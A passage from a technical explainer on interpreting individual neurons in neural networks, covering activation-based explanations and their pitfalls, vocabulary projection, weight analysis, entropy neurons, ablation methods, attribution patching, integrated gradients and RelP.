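Someone can also tamper with a model to make a neuron's top examples misleading. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) changed the top images for a whole layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, while reducing its accuracy by less than half a percentage point. One version of the attack put goldfish photographs among the top images for many units. The units' overall rankings of images changed much less, so a person who looked beyond the first few images would have had a better chance of noticing what the units normally did.

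Images made by optimisation can also be manipulated. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) modified networks so that these images showed arbitrary patterns, while the networks still classified ordinary photographs almost as before.

Most people who study a network have no reason to suspect tampering, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an ordinary classifier, Inception-V1. Each unit in its last layer corresponds to one class, so the correct explanation is known. They generated an image that strongly activated each unit, ran it through the network, and compared the activations in every earlier layer with those for real photographs of the same class. They scored similarity on a scale where 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes. The generated images scored close to 0 through roughly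 the first two thirds of the network and higher only after that. An image could therefore activate the "cat" unit without activating most of the earlier units that photographs of cats activate.

Knowing a unit's maximum and minimum activations is also not enough to guarantee accurate predictions for other images. Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 10, and we know only these two values and one image that produces each of them. If we guess 5 for every other image, we will be wrong by at most 5. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no rule based on this information can guarantee a smaller error for all networks with the same two extremes.

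This is a worst case, and units in trained networks are probably more predictable. The proof also covers only explanations based on the extremes. Each additional recorded activation rules out some of the possible functions, so wider sampling can reduce this limit too.

### Encoded information and used information

Even if we knew everything about a neuron's activations, we still wouldn't know its role in the network. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) distinguishes information that a model encodes from information that it uses. A group of neurons encodes tense if we can work out a verb's tense from their activations. The model uses this information only if changing it in those neurons would change the model's output.

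To show that the two can differ, Antverg and Belinkov ranked coordinates of the word vectors in a multilingual version of BERT by how strongly they were related to grammatical properties such as tense. They compared three rankings. One came from a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict the property from the coordinates, and it was the best at finding small groups of coordinates from which a classifier could predict the property. Another was based on comparing each coordinate's average values, for example on past-tense and present-tense words, and usually did worse on this test.

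They then tried to change the tense of a word by shifting its top-ranked coordinates from the average for one tense towards the average for the other. An intervention succeeded if it changed the tense but kept the verb, for example by turning *makes* into *made*. For English tense in the second layer, with the ranking by averages, changing 30 coordinates succeeded in 38 per cent of predictions. With the probe's ranking, the success rate reached only 26 per cent, and that took 150 coordinates. Both rankings came entirely from activations and labels, and it took an intervention to find out which one better identified the coordinates that the model used.

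The type of intervention also mattered. For grammatical gender in Spanish, shifting 50 coordinates in the second layer produced the intended change in 37 per cent of predictions. Setting them to zero never produced that change and caused errors of any kind in only 1 per cent of predictions, so zeroing alone would have made them look almost irrelevant.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary language models and on models with random weights. In many settings, automatically written explanations of the autoencoders' features scored about equally well for both, even though the random models had learned nothing. Text is itself structured, and even a random network preserves some of that structure. A good explanation of what activates a feature is therefore not evidence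 that the feature is useful to the model, and there is no obvious reason why neurons would be different.

### Testing explanations by intervention

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* includes a second test, which asks whether neurons affect the model's answers in the way their explanations suggest. Take the prompt "The year after 2023 is", to which the model responds with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, giving it the activation it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the response to 2001. This procedure is called an interchange intervention:

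1. Run the model on the prompt with 2000 and save the neuron's activation.
2. Run it on the prompt with 2023, but replace the neuron's activation with the saved one.
3. Check whether the model responds with 2001.

The researchers applied it to groups of neurons with related explanations, because a concept may be spread over many neurons. They chose tasks involving numbers, verb tense or national capitals, and measured how often the output changed as expected. In each case, they compared the neurons whose GPT-4 explanations best matched the concept with the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

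On every task except numbers, the neurons chosen from GPT-4's explanations did about as well as random ones. The MLP neurons still had an effect, since replacing the activations of all the neurons in the layers under test could change the answers. Activations were also useful for finding the important neurons. A third group, chosen because their activations were high on the relevant words in the test prompts and low on others, did much better than the other two. In the first layer, the top 20 per cent of neurons by this measure accounted for 80 per cent of the effect.

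Inaccurate explanations therefore caused part of the failure, and better sampling might help with that part. The third group also shows the limits of recording activations. High activation on the right words was a good clue to which neurons mattered, but only replacing those activations could confirm that they did.

The researchers found no task in which changing one neuron was enough to change the answer as predicted. Arora and colleagues later found a neuron that could do this in another model. According to its description, the neuron is active on the word "is" in text about state capitals. But in more than half of their examples, scaling its activation up or down could switch the model's top answer between a capital, such as *Austin*, and its state, *Texas*.

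## What can be read from a neuron's weights alone?

A neuron's weights, unlike its activations, do not depend on the input text. Researchers can use the output weights to find tokens that the neuron promotes, and sometimes the input weights to find what activates it.

### Vocabulary projection

Recall that a neuron's direct term in the logit of token t is a · (w_out · u_t). If we ignore later layers and the final normalisation, the neuron changes all the logits at once by

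W_U (a · w_out) = a · (W_U w_out)

where W_U is the unembedding. The product W_U w_out has one number for each token in the vocabulary, and the activation a only scales these numbers. Researchers call this calculation vocabulary projection. Sorting the result puts the tokens that the neuron raises most at the top and those it lowers most at the bottom.

In the earlier example, the number for *into* was 0.3. Suppose the numbers for *onto* and *and* are 0.2 and −0.4. An activation of 2 would change the three logits by 0.6, 0.4 and −0.8. If the neuron is gated and its activation is −1, the changes are −0.3, −0.2 and 0.4, which promotes *and*. A gated neuron can therefore promote tokens at either end of the list, depending on the sign of its activation.

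Some lists are easy to interpret and others are not. For one neuron in layer 13 of Llama-3.2-1B, the five largest numbers all belong to forms of *coming* and *up*. For another in the same layer, they belong to *hazi*, *unders*, *Lak*, *OK* and *igrants*, and all five numbers are small. A list can also mix several groups of tokens if the neuron is polysemantic. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) is about separating these groups.

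The size of the numbers in a neuron's projection means little without the activations. Multiplying a gated neuron's w_in by 10 and dividing its w_out by 10 leaves its effect on the model unchanged, but makes every number in its projection ten times smaller. A projection can rank tokens for one neuron, but it therefore can't show on its own which of two neurons has the larger effect on a token.

The projection also leaves out the final normalisation and the effects of later layers. The normalisation divides the residual vector by a measure of its size, which usually scales a neuron's direct effect by the same factor for every token and so preserves the token ranking. Later layers are a bigger problem because each of them can respond to the neuron's output by adding something else or cancelling it, and a neuron in the third of 32 layers has 29 layers after it. Many early neurons probably prepare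 information for later layers rather than promote particular next tokens, while the unembedding is suited to the final residual stream.

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) found that descriptions based on vocabulary projection matched a model's output worst in the early layers and gradually improved in later ones. Gerstner and Schütze note that neurons with a clear set of promoted or suppressed tokens tend to be in the last layers.

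### The " an" neuron

GPT-2 Large has to predict *a* or *an* before it produces the word that follows. Two researchers at a hackathon looked for the part of the model responsible for this prediction. Given their prompt about picking an apple, the model assigned a probability of 64 per cent to the token " an" (the space is part of the token). Replacing *apple* with *lemon* made " a" the top prediction.

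They then ran the lemon prompt again, but gave one neuron at a time the activation it had on the apple prompt. Changing neuron 892 in layer 31 alone recovered 50 per cent of the original difference between the logits of " an" and " a". Doing the same for the layer's whole MLP recovered 49 per cent, so on balance the other neurons in that layer contributed nothing.

The neuron's weights suggest the same role. Its projection has a clear peak at " an" and variants such as "An", and no other neuron in the model has as high a value for " an".

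Its activations are also consistent with this, but only if one looks at the token after the activating one. In the top-activating examples, the neuron is active on whatever word comes just before *an*. Across about ten million tokens of varied text, " an" was the top prediction more often as the activation rose, and nearly always at the highest activations. Someone who looked only at the highlighted words could easily miss this. *NeuronScope*, whose prompt forbids explanations that depend on later words, would have had to leave *an* out.

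This neuron is close to the ideal case for vocabulary projection because only four layers come after it and it promotes essentially one word. When the researchers tried the same analysis on a neuron with a high number for " though", its activation was much less clearly related to the prediction of " though", partly because the neuron also promotes " however". They then searched for pairs of neurons and tokens that matched each other and little else. In the five best pairs, the token was more often the model's top prediction as the neuron's activation rose, but these pairs were the cleanest in the model and are weak evidence about typical neurons.

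### Do weights describe a neuron better than examples do?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared descriptions based on inputs with descriptions based on outputs, for both neurons and sparse autoencoder features. They used three methods, each of which gives different evidence to the same explainer model, GPT-4o mini:

- MaxAct uses five top-activating sentences.
- VocabProj uses the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens in the vocabulary projection.
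- TokenChange uses the tokens whose logits change most, on average, when the researchers fix the neuron or feature at a high activation on 32 random prompts.

TokenChange requires running the model, so it doesn't rely on weights alone, but it does include the effects of later layers.

Each description then had to pass two tests. For the input test, a language model read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that should not. The description passed if the neuron's average activation was higher on the first five. For the steering test, the researchers fixed the neuron's activation at several strong values while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think", then did the same with two other randomly chosen neurons. A judge model read the description and the three sets of texts and had to pick the described neuron's set, with a one-in-three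 chance of guessing correctly.

The results for 2,560 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 80 from each layer, were as follows.

| Source of the description | Passed input test | Passed steering test |
|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 85.6% | 36.9% |
| Choi and colleagues' best-of-many version of MaxAct | 89.8% | 39.0% |
| VocabProj | 71.2% | 45.8% |
| TokenChange | 74.0% | 43.8% |
| All three, evidence pooled for one description | 86.2% | 41.8% |
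| All three, separate descriptions joined together | 84.9% | 44.6% |

The margins of error are between one and two percentage points. Descriptions from top-activating sentences predicted well what activates a neuron, but were only slightly better than guessing at identifying its effect on generated text. Choi and colleagues' more elaborate pipeline raised the input score by about four points and the steering score by two, which is roughly within the margin of error. Vocabulary projection did better on the steering test, although the judge still chose the wrong texts more than half the time.

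Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that the steering scores may be low partly because a single MLP neuron makes only a small change to the residual stream. The test is also noisy, and it is somewhat artificial because it fixes the activation at every position, including those where the neuron would normally be inactive.

For these neurons, joining the three descriptions produced a single text that did almost as well on both inputs and steering as the best simple method for each. It scored about a point below MaxAct on inputs and about a point below VocabProj on steering.

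Combining methods helped more with sparse autoencoder features. For features of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, MaxAct passed 56.6 per cent of input tests and VocabProj passed 56.5 per cent of steering tests, while the best combinations passed 67.0 and 66.9 per cent respectively. For features of the same model's MLP layers, the best single methods passed 50.4 per cent of input tests and 40.3 per cent of steering tests, while the best combinations passed 56.6 and 49.9 per cent.

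VocabProj's advantage over MaxAct in steering did not hold for features of Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream, where VocabProj scored 64.2 per cent and MaxAct scored 71.8 per cent.

Input scores for neurons and features are not directly comparable. A gated neuron nearly always has some nonzero activation, so a meaningless description would pass the input test about half the time. A sparse autoencoder feature is zero on most text, so with a meaningless description both sets of sentences would often average zero and the description would fail. This probably explains part of the gap between 85.6 per cent for neurons and the much lower scores for features.

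### How often the two descriptions agree

Gur-Arieh and colleagues read and compared the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 sparse autoencoder features from Gemma-2-2B. The two descriptions were similar for 41 per cent of the features. For 23 per cent, each covered a different aspect of the feature. For another 23 per cent, the VocabProj description gave a more general version of the concept in the MaxAct examples. For the remaining 13 per cent, the descriptions had no clear relationship.

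One complementary feature was active on sentences about competition in business and finance, while amplifying it promoted the concept of war. Together, these findings suggest expressions such as *trade war* and *bidding war*, which neither finding would have been enough to identify alone. In one unrelated pair, MaxAct described the feature as mentions of notable places, organisations or events, while VocabProj described it as self-reflection and purpose.

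The analysis covered only descriptions that had passed both tests. Disagreement may be more common among all features, since a wrong description is likely to differ from a correct one. The researchers did not examine MLP neurons in this way, so the percentages are not estimates for them.

The methods also differ greatly in how much computation they need. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that finding top-activating examples for all the MLP features of Gemma-2-2B takes about 3.9 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, even with a small sample of 25,000 sequences. Vocabulary projection takes about 2.8 × 10¹⁴, or 140 times fewer.

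Output-based descriptions can also be useful when there are no activating examples. Some sparse autoencoder features are "dead", meaning that they did not activate on any text in the dataset used to study them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues generated new prompts for 1,850 dead features of Gemma-2-2B, using the tokens that VocabProj and TokenChange had found for each feature. They tried 150 sentences written by a language model and 1,450 random combinations of the tokens per feature. They found at least one activating prompt for 62 per cent of the residual stream features and 9 per cent of the MLP features.

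Of the 576 revived features, 423 activated on a prompt of only two tokens, the marker that opens a text and one token from the lists. These features could clearly activate, but the original dataset lacked inputs that activate them. But such short prompts are unlike most real text, so the experiment doesn't show that the features matter in ordinary use.

### Reading input and output weights together

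Vocabulary projection uses only the output weights. Comparing them with the input weights can show whether a neuron strengthens something already in the residual stream, removes it, or responds to one thing by writing another. The " an" neuron's input weights also have a high dot product with the vector for " an", so the neuron seems to respond partly to an existing prediction of *an* and strengthen it.

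Gerstner and Schütze studied this relationship in 12 language models using the cosine similarity of the weights:

cos(w_in, w_out) = (w_in · w_out) ÷ (‖w_in‖ ‖w_out‖)

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Two random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a cosine far from zero is unlikely to arise by chance.

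For a neuron without a gate, a positive cosine means the neuron adds more of the direction it detects, which Gerstner and Schütze call enrichment. A negative cosine means it removes some of that direction, which they call depletion. A gated neuron also has the vector w_gate, so there are six possibilities. Gerstner and Schütze count a cosine as clearly different from zero if it is above 0.5 or below −0.5.

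| w_out compared with w_in | w_out aligned with w_gate | w_out not aligned with w_gate |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Opposite | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Roughly perpendicular | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

In conditional enrichment, for example, w_in and w_out might both represent the prediction *review*, while w_gate detects that the next word should be a verb. The neuron would then strengthen an existing prediction of *review*, but only where a verb fits.

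In Llama-3.2-3B, 25 per cent of neurons wrote in a direction similar or opposite to one they read. In layers 7 to 11, the share reached 50 per cent. More than 80 per cent of these neurons were conditional enrichment neurons. In all 12 models, the typical cosine between w_in and w_out was positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end.

Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the earlier neurons add related information, for example by writing *Dublin* when the residual stream contains *Ireland*, and that the later ones remove information no longer needed for the prediction. They had not yet tested this by ablation. The pattern also does not hold for every language model. Other researchers found that depletion in GPT-2, which has no gates, occurs mostly in earlier layers.

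The two reading vectors of a gated neuron are usually close to perpendicular, but they can still detect the same concept. For example, w_gate = (1, 0) and w_in = (0, 1) are perpendicular, but both have a cosine of about 0.71 with (1, 1). If both reading vectors were (1, 0), the neuron would have a positive activation for half of all directions in the plane. With the perpendicular pair, its activation is strongly positive only in the quarter where both coordinates are positive. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking, and it lets the neuron detect a concept more precisely.

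They also projected all three weight vectors of six neurons in OLMo-7B onto the vocabulary and compared the results with the neurons' activations on 20 million tokens. One neuron's gate and input weights both matched *well*, and its output promoted *well*. It activated most strongly on *Oh* in a passage that continued with *Oh, well*. Another neuron promoted *these* when the residual stream contained predictions such as *today* or *nowadays* but not *these*. It activated in a sentence about how quickly social media tools come and go, where *these days* would have fitted.

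A depletion neuron for *again* was harder to explain. Its weights suggested that it would reduce the prediction of *again*, but it reinforced that prediction on words such as *once*, where *again* was a plausible next word. The gate value w_gate · x was slightly negative there, and Swish turns slightly negative inputs into slightly negative outputs, not zero, which reversed the sign of the activation. The weights contained everything needed to calculate this, but the researchers also needed real activations to find out that it happened.

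Gerstner and Schütze chose all six neurons from the last layers because they expected them to be interpretable. They also warn that a cosine does not measure meaning, since perpendicular vectors can represent the same concept and similar vectors can represent different ones.

### Predicting which texts activate a neuron

In the first layer, it is sometimes possible to predict from weights which kinds of text activate a neuron. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, did this for GPT-2 Small. A first-layer neuron receives information about earlier tokens through the attention heads in the same layer. The difficulty is that the weight a head gives to one token depends on all the others:

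attention to token i = (position factor × content factor) ÷ (sum of these products over all tokens so far)

The numerator can be calculated approximately from the model's weights for any token, but the sum changes with the text. Gibson found that it is fairly stable for heads that spread their attention over many tokens and don't strongly prefer particular ones. Such a sum resembles an average over a large sample. He measured it on a single "calibration text" for six of these heads and then treated it as fixed. The heads' combined contribution to the neuron's weighted sum z is then approximately

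Σ pᵢ · c(xᵢ)

where pᵢ depends on how far back token i is, and c(xᵢ) is the amount by which that token raises or lowers z. Calculating c for every token in the vocabulary gives a ranked list, much like a vocabulary projection, but for the context that activates the neuron.

The list for neuron 704 had *UK*, *British*, *favour*, *Labour* and *centre* near the top, and *program*, *mom*, *favor* and *color* near the bottom. It distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. The neuron was not active on the calibration text, so searching that text for activating examples could not have found it. Gibson found hundreds of neurons that respond to properties of the surrounding text, including neurons for astronomy, religion and computer code.

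On 1,000 random texts, the median correlation between the six heads' approximate and true contributions was about 0.95. This figure does not cover the rest of the neuron's activation. The approximation was worse for texts with unusual numbers of common words such as *the*. For example, it underestimated how strongly the Bible affects the religion neuron. A calibration text from the same domain could reduce such errors.

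Because this method doesn't search a dataset for top examples, it is less vulnerable to the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT. But it depends on the neurons being in the first layer, where their inputs are simple functions of the tokens, and on how the model represents position. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding, while many newer models rotate the vectors used in attention, which makes the position and content factors much harder to separate. Gibson looked only at what activates these neurons, so the list for neuron 704 doesn't show what the model does after detecting Commonwealth English.

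### Neurons that vocabulary projection misses

Some neurons have an important effect on predictions even though their projections are almost flat. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied a group that *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) had named entropy neurons. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so high entropy means low confidence.

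Entropy neurons are in the last layer and have unusually large output weights. This suggests that they have a function, because training with weight decay penalises large weights and would be expected to shrink them if they had none. Projecting the output weights onto the vocabulary does not reveal this function, because W_U w_out is nearly the same for every token, and adding the same amount to every logit does not change the output probabilities.

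They work through the final normalisation, which vocabulary projection ignores. Leaving out the normalisation's other steps, the logits are

W_U (x + a · w_out) ÷ s

where x is the rest of the residual stream and s measures the spread of the values in the whole vector, x + a · w_out. If W_U w_out is close to zero, the neuron's own term disappears from the numerator. But a large a · w_out still makes s larger, and this shrinks all the logits.

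Suppose three tokens have logits 4, 2 and 0. Their probabilities are about 87, 12 and 2 per cent. If the neuron doubles s, the logits halve to 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The first token is still the most likely, but its probability is lower.

This is possible because the unembedding barely responds to certain directions in the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions have almost no effect on the logits. Stolfo and colleagues found that the entropy neurons write almost entirely into this subspace. They found similar neurons in models from several other families, including LLaMA2 7B.

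To test the mechanism, they replaced a neuron's activation with its average value and measured how much the loss changed, then repeated the measurement while keeping s at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results were about the same. For six entropy neurons, keeping s fixed removed much of the effect on the loss, and in some cases nearly all of it.

One of these neurons, number 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, slightly increases the loss when the model's prediction is right but reduces it when the model is confident and wrong, so it seems to limit the harm from confident mistakes. Its effect was especially clear when Stolfo and colleagues repeated passages of 100 tokens, which makes the next token easy to predict the second time. When they kept the neuron's activation from rising above its average for the first copy, the entropy of the predictions in the second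 copy fell by as much as 70 per cent, meaning that the model became much more confident.

Vocabulary projection fails for entropy neurons, but their weights are still informative. Researchers first noticed these neurons because of their weights, and Stolfo and colleagues could identify them by calculating how much of w_out lies in the directions to which the unembedding barely responds. The weights didn't show when the neurons are active, such as on repeated text.

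Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, whose projections could mislead. These neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in the training data. One in Pythia 410M lowers common tokens and raises rare ones. A list of its top 50 tokens would probably look like unrelated rare words, because the pattern is spread across the entire vocabulary. This neuron brings the model's predictions closer to the actual frequencies of tokens, because the model otherwise tends to predict common tokens more often than they occur.

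## How is a neuron's effect on a particular prediction measured?

A neuron's weights determine what it adds to the residual stream at a given activation, but its effect on a prediction also depends on how the rest of the network uses that addition. The most direct way to measure this effect is ablation, which replaces the neuron's activation with zero or another value and measures how the prediction changes. The result depends on the replacement value, and later layers can react in ways that distort it. Ablating neurons one at a time is also slow, so researchers often estimate the result from gradients.

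### Three kinds of ablation

Researchers mostly use one of three replacement values:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, so the neuron adds nothing to the residual stream.
- Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over a reference set of texts, so the neuron adds the same vector whatever the input is.
- Resampling ablation uses the neuron's activation on another, randomly chosen text.

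If a neuron's activation is zero on almost all text, its average is close to zero and its activation on a random text is usually zero, so the three methods mostly agree. They can disagree sharply about a neuron that is always partly on. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on average and 5.2 at *milk* in *She poured milk into her coffee*, and w_out · u_t is 0.3 for *into*.

| Ablation | New activation | Change in the neuron's direct term for *into* |
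|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −1.56 |
| Mean | 5 | −0.06 |
| Resampling, one random text | 4.6 | −0.18 |
| Resampling, another random text | 5.9 | +0.21 |

Zero ablation shows the neuron having a large effect on this prediction, while mean ablation shows almost none. The results differ because the constant part of the neuron's output works like a bias. Later layers may depend on it, but it carries no information about this particular sentence. Zero ablation counts that part as the neuron's effect, and mean ablation leaves it out. Top Impact, Oikarinen and Weng's measure for ResNet-50, uses zero ablation and so includes the constant part.

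Arora and colleagues found 12 such neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when they scored neurons by their estimated effect compared with an activation of zero. The 12 were among the important neurons in every dataset and at many token positions. They were always active and seemed to carry no information about the task, so the researchers removed them by hand.

Mean ablation also depends on the reference texts. If a neuron is inactive on most text but has an activation of 5 on every prompt in a test set, its average is near 0 over general text and 5 over the test set. Using the second average would hide its contribution completely. Resampling avoids a fixed average but adds noise, as the last two rows of the table suggest, so a stable result requires many replacement texts.

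### Inputs that later layers never saw in training

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which ablating a component can harm a prediction. One is deletion, where the model loses information that the component carried about the input. The other is spoofing, where the replacement value itself causes harm. This value may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may contradict the rest of the residual stream, producing a combination that never occurred in training and that later layers may not handle sensibly. Only the harm from deletion measures how much the model needed the component.

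To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least damage:

a* = arg min over a of the average loss when the component's value is a

The loss here measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the original ones. No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower expected loss than the best constant, because the expected loss of a random replacement is an average of the losses for different constants, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it. Any additional damage from zero, mean or resampling ablation must therefore be due to spoofing.

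They tested this on GPT-2 Small with prompts in which one of two people gives something to the other and the model has to name the recipient. For the median component, the optimal constant caused 11 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 33 per cent as much as mean ablation and 18 per cent as much as resampling. Most of what the usual methods measured was therefore spoofing. The components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks. A single neuron usually changes the residual stream much less, so the distortion may be smaller.

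Spoofing can also change which components seem important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking of components with that of a more careful intervention, which replaces a component's value with its value on the same prompt with different names. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resampling ablation, and 0.91 for the optimal constant. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports the practical consequence that researchers cutting a model down to the parts needed for one task had to keep more components if they used zero ablation.

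### Compensation by later layers

Spoofing makes a component look more important than it is, while compensation makes it look less important. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied compensation in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family and factual prompts, such as one about the sport a named athlete plays.

In one study, researchers measured each layer's effect on the logit of the model's top answer in two ways. For the direct effect, they multiplied the layer's output by the unembedding, as in vocabulary projection. For the total effect, they ablated the layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, then ran the rest of the model and measured the change in the logit. Ablation removes the direct effect and may also disrupt later layers, so one would expect it to lower the logit by at least the direct effect. For most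 prompts and layers, it lowered the logit by less than that.

In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the top answer's logit than in the intact model, which made up for part of the lost contribution. Many later MLP layers, which normally lowered this logit, lowered it less after the ablation. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training, so dropout was not the cause of this compensation.

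The final normalisation can also compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) shows this with an attention head in the last layer of Pythia-160M. In this model, attention and the MLP of the same layer run in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after the head. When the researchers ablated the head, the normalisation's scale changed, which restored part of the lost logit. They chose this head because it illustrated the point well. Suppose a token leads another by 10 logits, of which 2 come from the head, and removing the head makes the scale s 10 per cent smaller. The new lead is (10 − 2) ÷ 0.9 ≈ 8.9, so it falls by 1.1 instead of 2.

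These experiments involved attention layers and heads, and ablating one MLP neuron may cause less compensation. But they show that a small ablation effect doesn't prove that a component contributes little in the intact model. The direct effect and the ablation effect are different quantities, and it is often worth measuring both.

### Estimating ablation from a gradient

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 458,752 MLP neurons. Ablating them separately, at one position in one sentence, would take one run of the later layers per neuron. Gradients give estimates of the effects of ablating every neuron at once.

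Let m(a) be the quantity of interest, such as the logit of *into*, when the neuron's activation is a and everything before the neuron stays the same. Zero ablation measures m(a) − m(0). If m were a straight line with slope m′(a), going from a to 0 would change it by −a · m′(a). This gives the first-order estimate

m(a) − m(0) ≈ a · m′(a)

which is the neuron's activation times its gradient. For any other replacement value a′, the estimate is (a − a′) · m′(a). Researchers call this version attribution patching when a′ comes from a second prompt. A single backward pass calculates m′(a) for every neuron in the model, so attribution patching needs only two forward passes and one backward pass in total.

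For a neuron in the last layer, the gradient of token t's logit with respect to the neuron's activation a is w_out · u_t, if the final normalisation is held fixed and its scale is included in u_t. Activation times gradient is then a · (w_out · u_t), which is the direct term from vocabulary projection. For neurons in earlier layers, the gradient also includes indirect effects through later attention heads and MLPs.

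The estimate fails when m is far from linear between 0 and a. Suppose a later neuron has the activation ReLU(1 − a) and lowers the logit of *into* by 4 times that amount. If our neuron has an activation of 2, the later neuron computes ReLU(−1) = 0 and does not change the logit. If we ablate our neuron, the later one computes ReLU(1) = 1 and the logit falls by 4, so the true effect is 4. But at a = 2, a slight change in a does not affect the later neuron, so the gradient and the estimate are both 0. This is called saturation, because raising our neuron's activation above 1 has no further effect.

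### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients repairs this by averaging the gradient over the whole path from the replacement value to the real activation:

(a − a′) · ∫₀¹ m′(a′ + α(a − a′)) dα

In the example, the gradient is 4 while the activation rises from 0 to 1, and 0 while it rises from 1 to 2. The average gradient is 2, and multiplying it by the activation of 2 gives the correct effect of 4. In practice, a computer averages the gradient over a limited number of steps. With ten evenly spaced activations from 0.2 to 2, only the four below 1 have a gradient of 4 (counting the gradient at exactly 1 as zero), so the average is 1.6 and the estimate is 2 · 1.6 = 3.2. A hundred steps would give 3.92.

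For one neuron, the exact integral equals the ablation effect, so calculating it one neuron at a time is pointless. The method saves time only if many neurons' activations change along their paths together, which also changes what the scores mean. Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 1, and the logit rises with their sum but stops rising when the sum reaches 1. Removing either neuron alone changes nothing, because the other is enough. If both activations rise from 0 to 1 together, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each neuron scores 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, the effect of removing both neurons. This property, called completeness, lets integrated gradients assign nonzero scores to redundant neurons that single ablations would miss.

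Integrated gradients was originally meant for a network's inputs, and Arora and colleagues describe three ways of adapting it to hidden neurons. The first moves the activations directly, as above. The second, called conductance, moves the network's input from a baseline to its real value and multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the neuron's activation during that step. The third also moves the input, but averages the gradients before multiplying by the neuron's total change, so it matches conductance only if the activation changes at a fairly constant rate. Two studies that both report integrated gradients for neurons may therefore have measured slightly different quantities.

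### Relevance propagation

Integrated gradients needs a backward pass for every step. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, propose a method that needs only one. They take its rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with an output score and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in turn, with rules designed to keep the total the same. RelP has the same form as attribution patching, but replaces the gradient with a coefficient ρ:

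(a − a′) · ρ

RelP calculates ρ with an ordinary backward pass that treats some parts of the network as constants, including the scale s of each normalisation step. Normalisation divides a vector by its size, so doubling the vector's length doesn't change the result. Activation times gradient, summed over the vector's entries, therefore comes to about zero, even if the prediction depends entirely on that vector. Holding s constant prevents this cancellation.

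RelP treats nonlinearities similarly. Swish(z) equals z multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, and RelP holds that factor constant. Swish reaches its minimum of about −0.28 at z = −1.28, where its slope is zero, so activation times gradient gives 0. RelP instead multiplies z by the factor, about 0.22, which gives −1.28 · 0.22 ≈ −0.28, the actual difference from Swish(0).

RelP also holds the attention weights constant and halves the gradient at each gate. If a gated neuron multiplies 2 by 3, activation times gradient gives each factor a score of 6, for a total of 12. Halving the gradient reduces each score to 3, so the total equals the neuron's output of 6.

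These rules matter more in deep models, where an ordinary gradient is a product of local slopes over many layers. Slopes measured at a single input can be unrepresentative, and the errors accumulate. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with real activation patching, which replaces each activation and reruns the model, on 100 pairs of prompts about giving something to someone. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP also did better on MLP outputs in the other seven models, which came from four model families. Its advantage was smaller for attention outputs.

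That comparison used the outputs of whole MLP layers. Arora and colleagues applied RelP to single neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, on sentences where the model must choose between verb forms such as *is* and *are*. They kept the highest-scoring neurons, set the others to their average activations, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct form remained. Neurons selected with RelP preserved more of this preference than the same number selected with integrated gradients, which needed ten backward passes. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of it.

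RelP doesn't solve every problem with gradients. In the saturation example, the later neuron's ReLU multiplies its input by 0, so RelP also gives a score of 0 where the true effect is 4. Because RelP holds the normalisation constant, it must also miss most of the effect of the entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied, which affect predictions mainly by changing s. It also leaves out any effect that a neuron has by changing what later attention heads attend to. RelP's good results show that such effects were small on the tasks tested, but they may be larger on others.

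### Active units and contributing units

Researchers can use these methods to compare the units most active on an input with those that contribute most to the output. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* does this for ResNet-50. For each of 50,000 images, it uses integrated gradients with ten steps to measure each unit's contribution to the logit of the network's top class.

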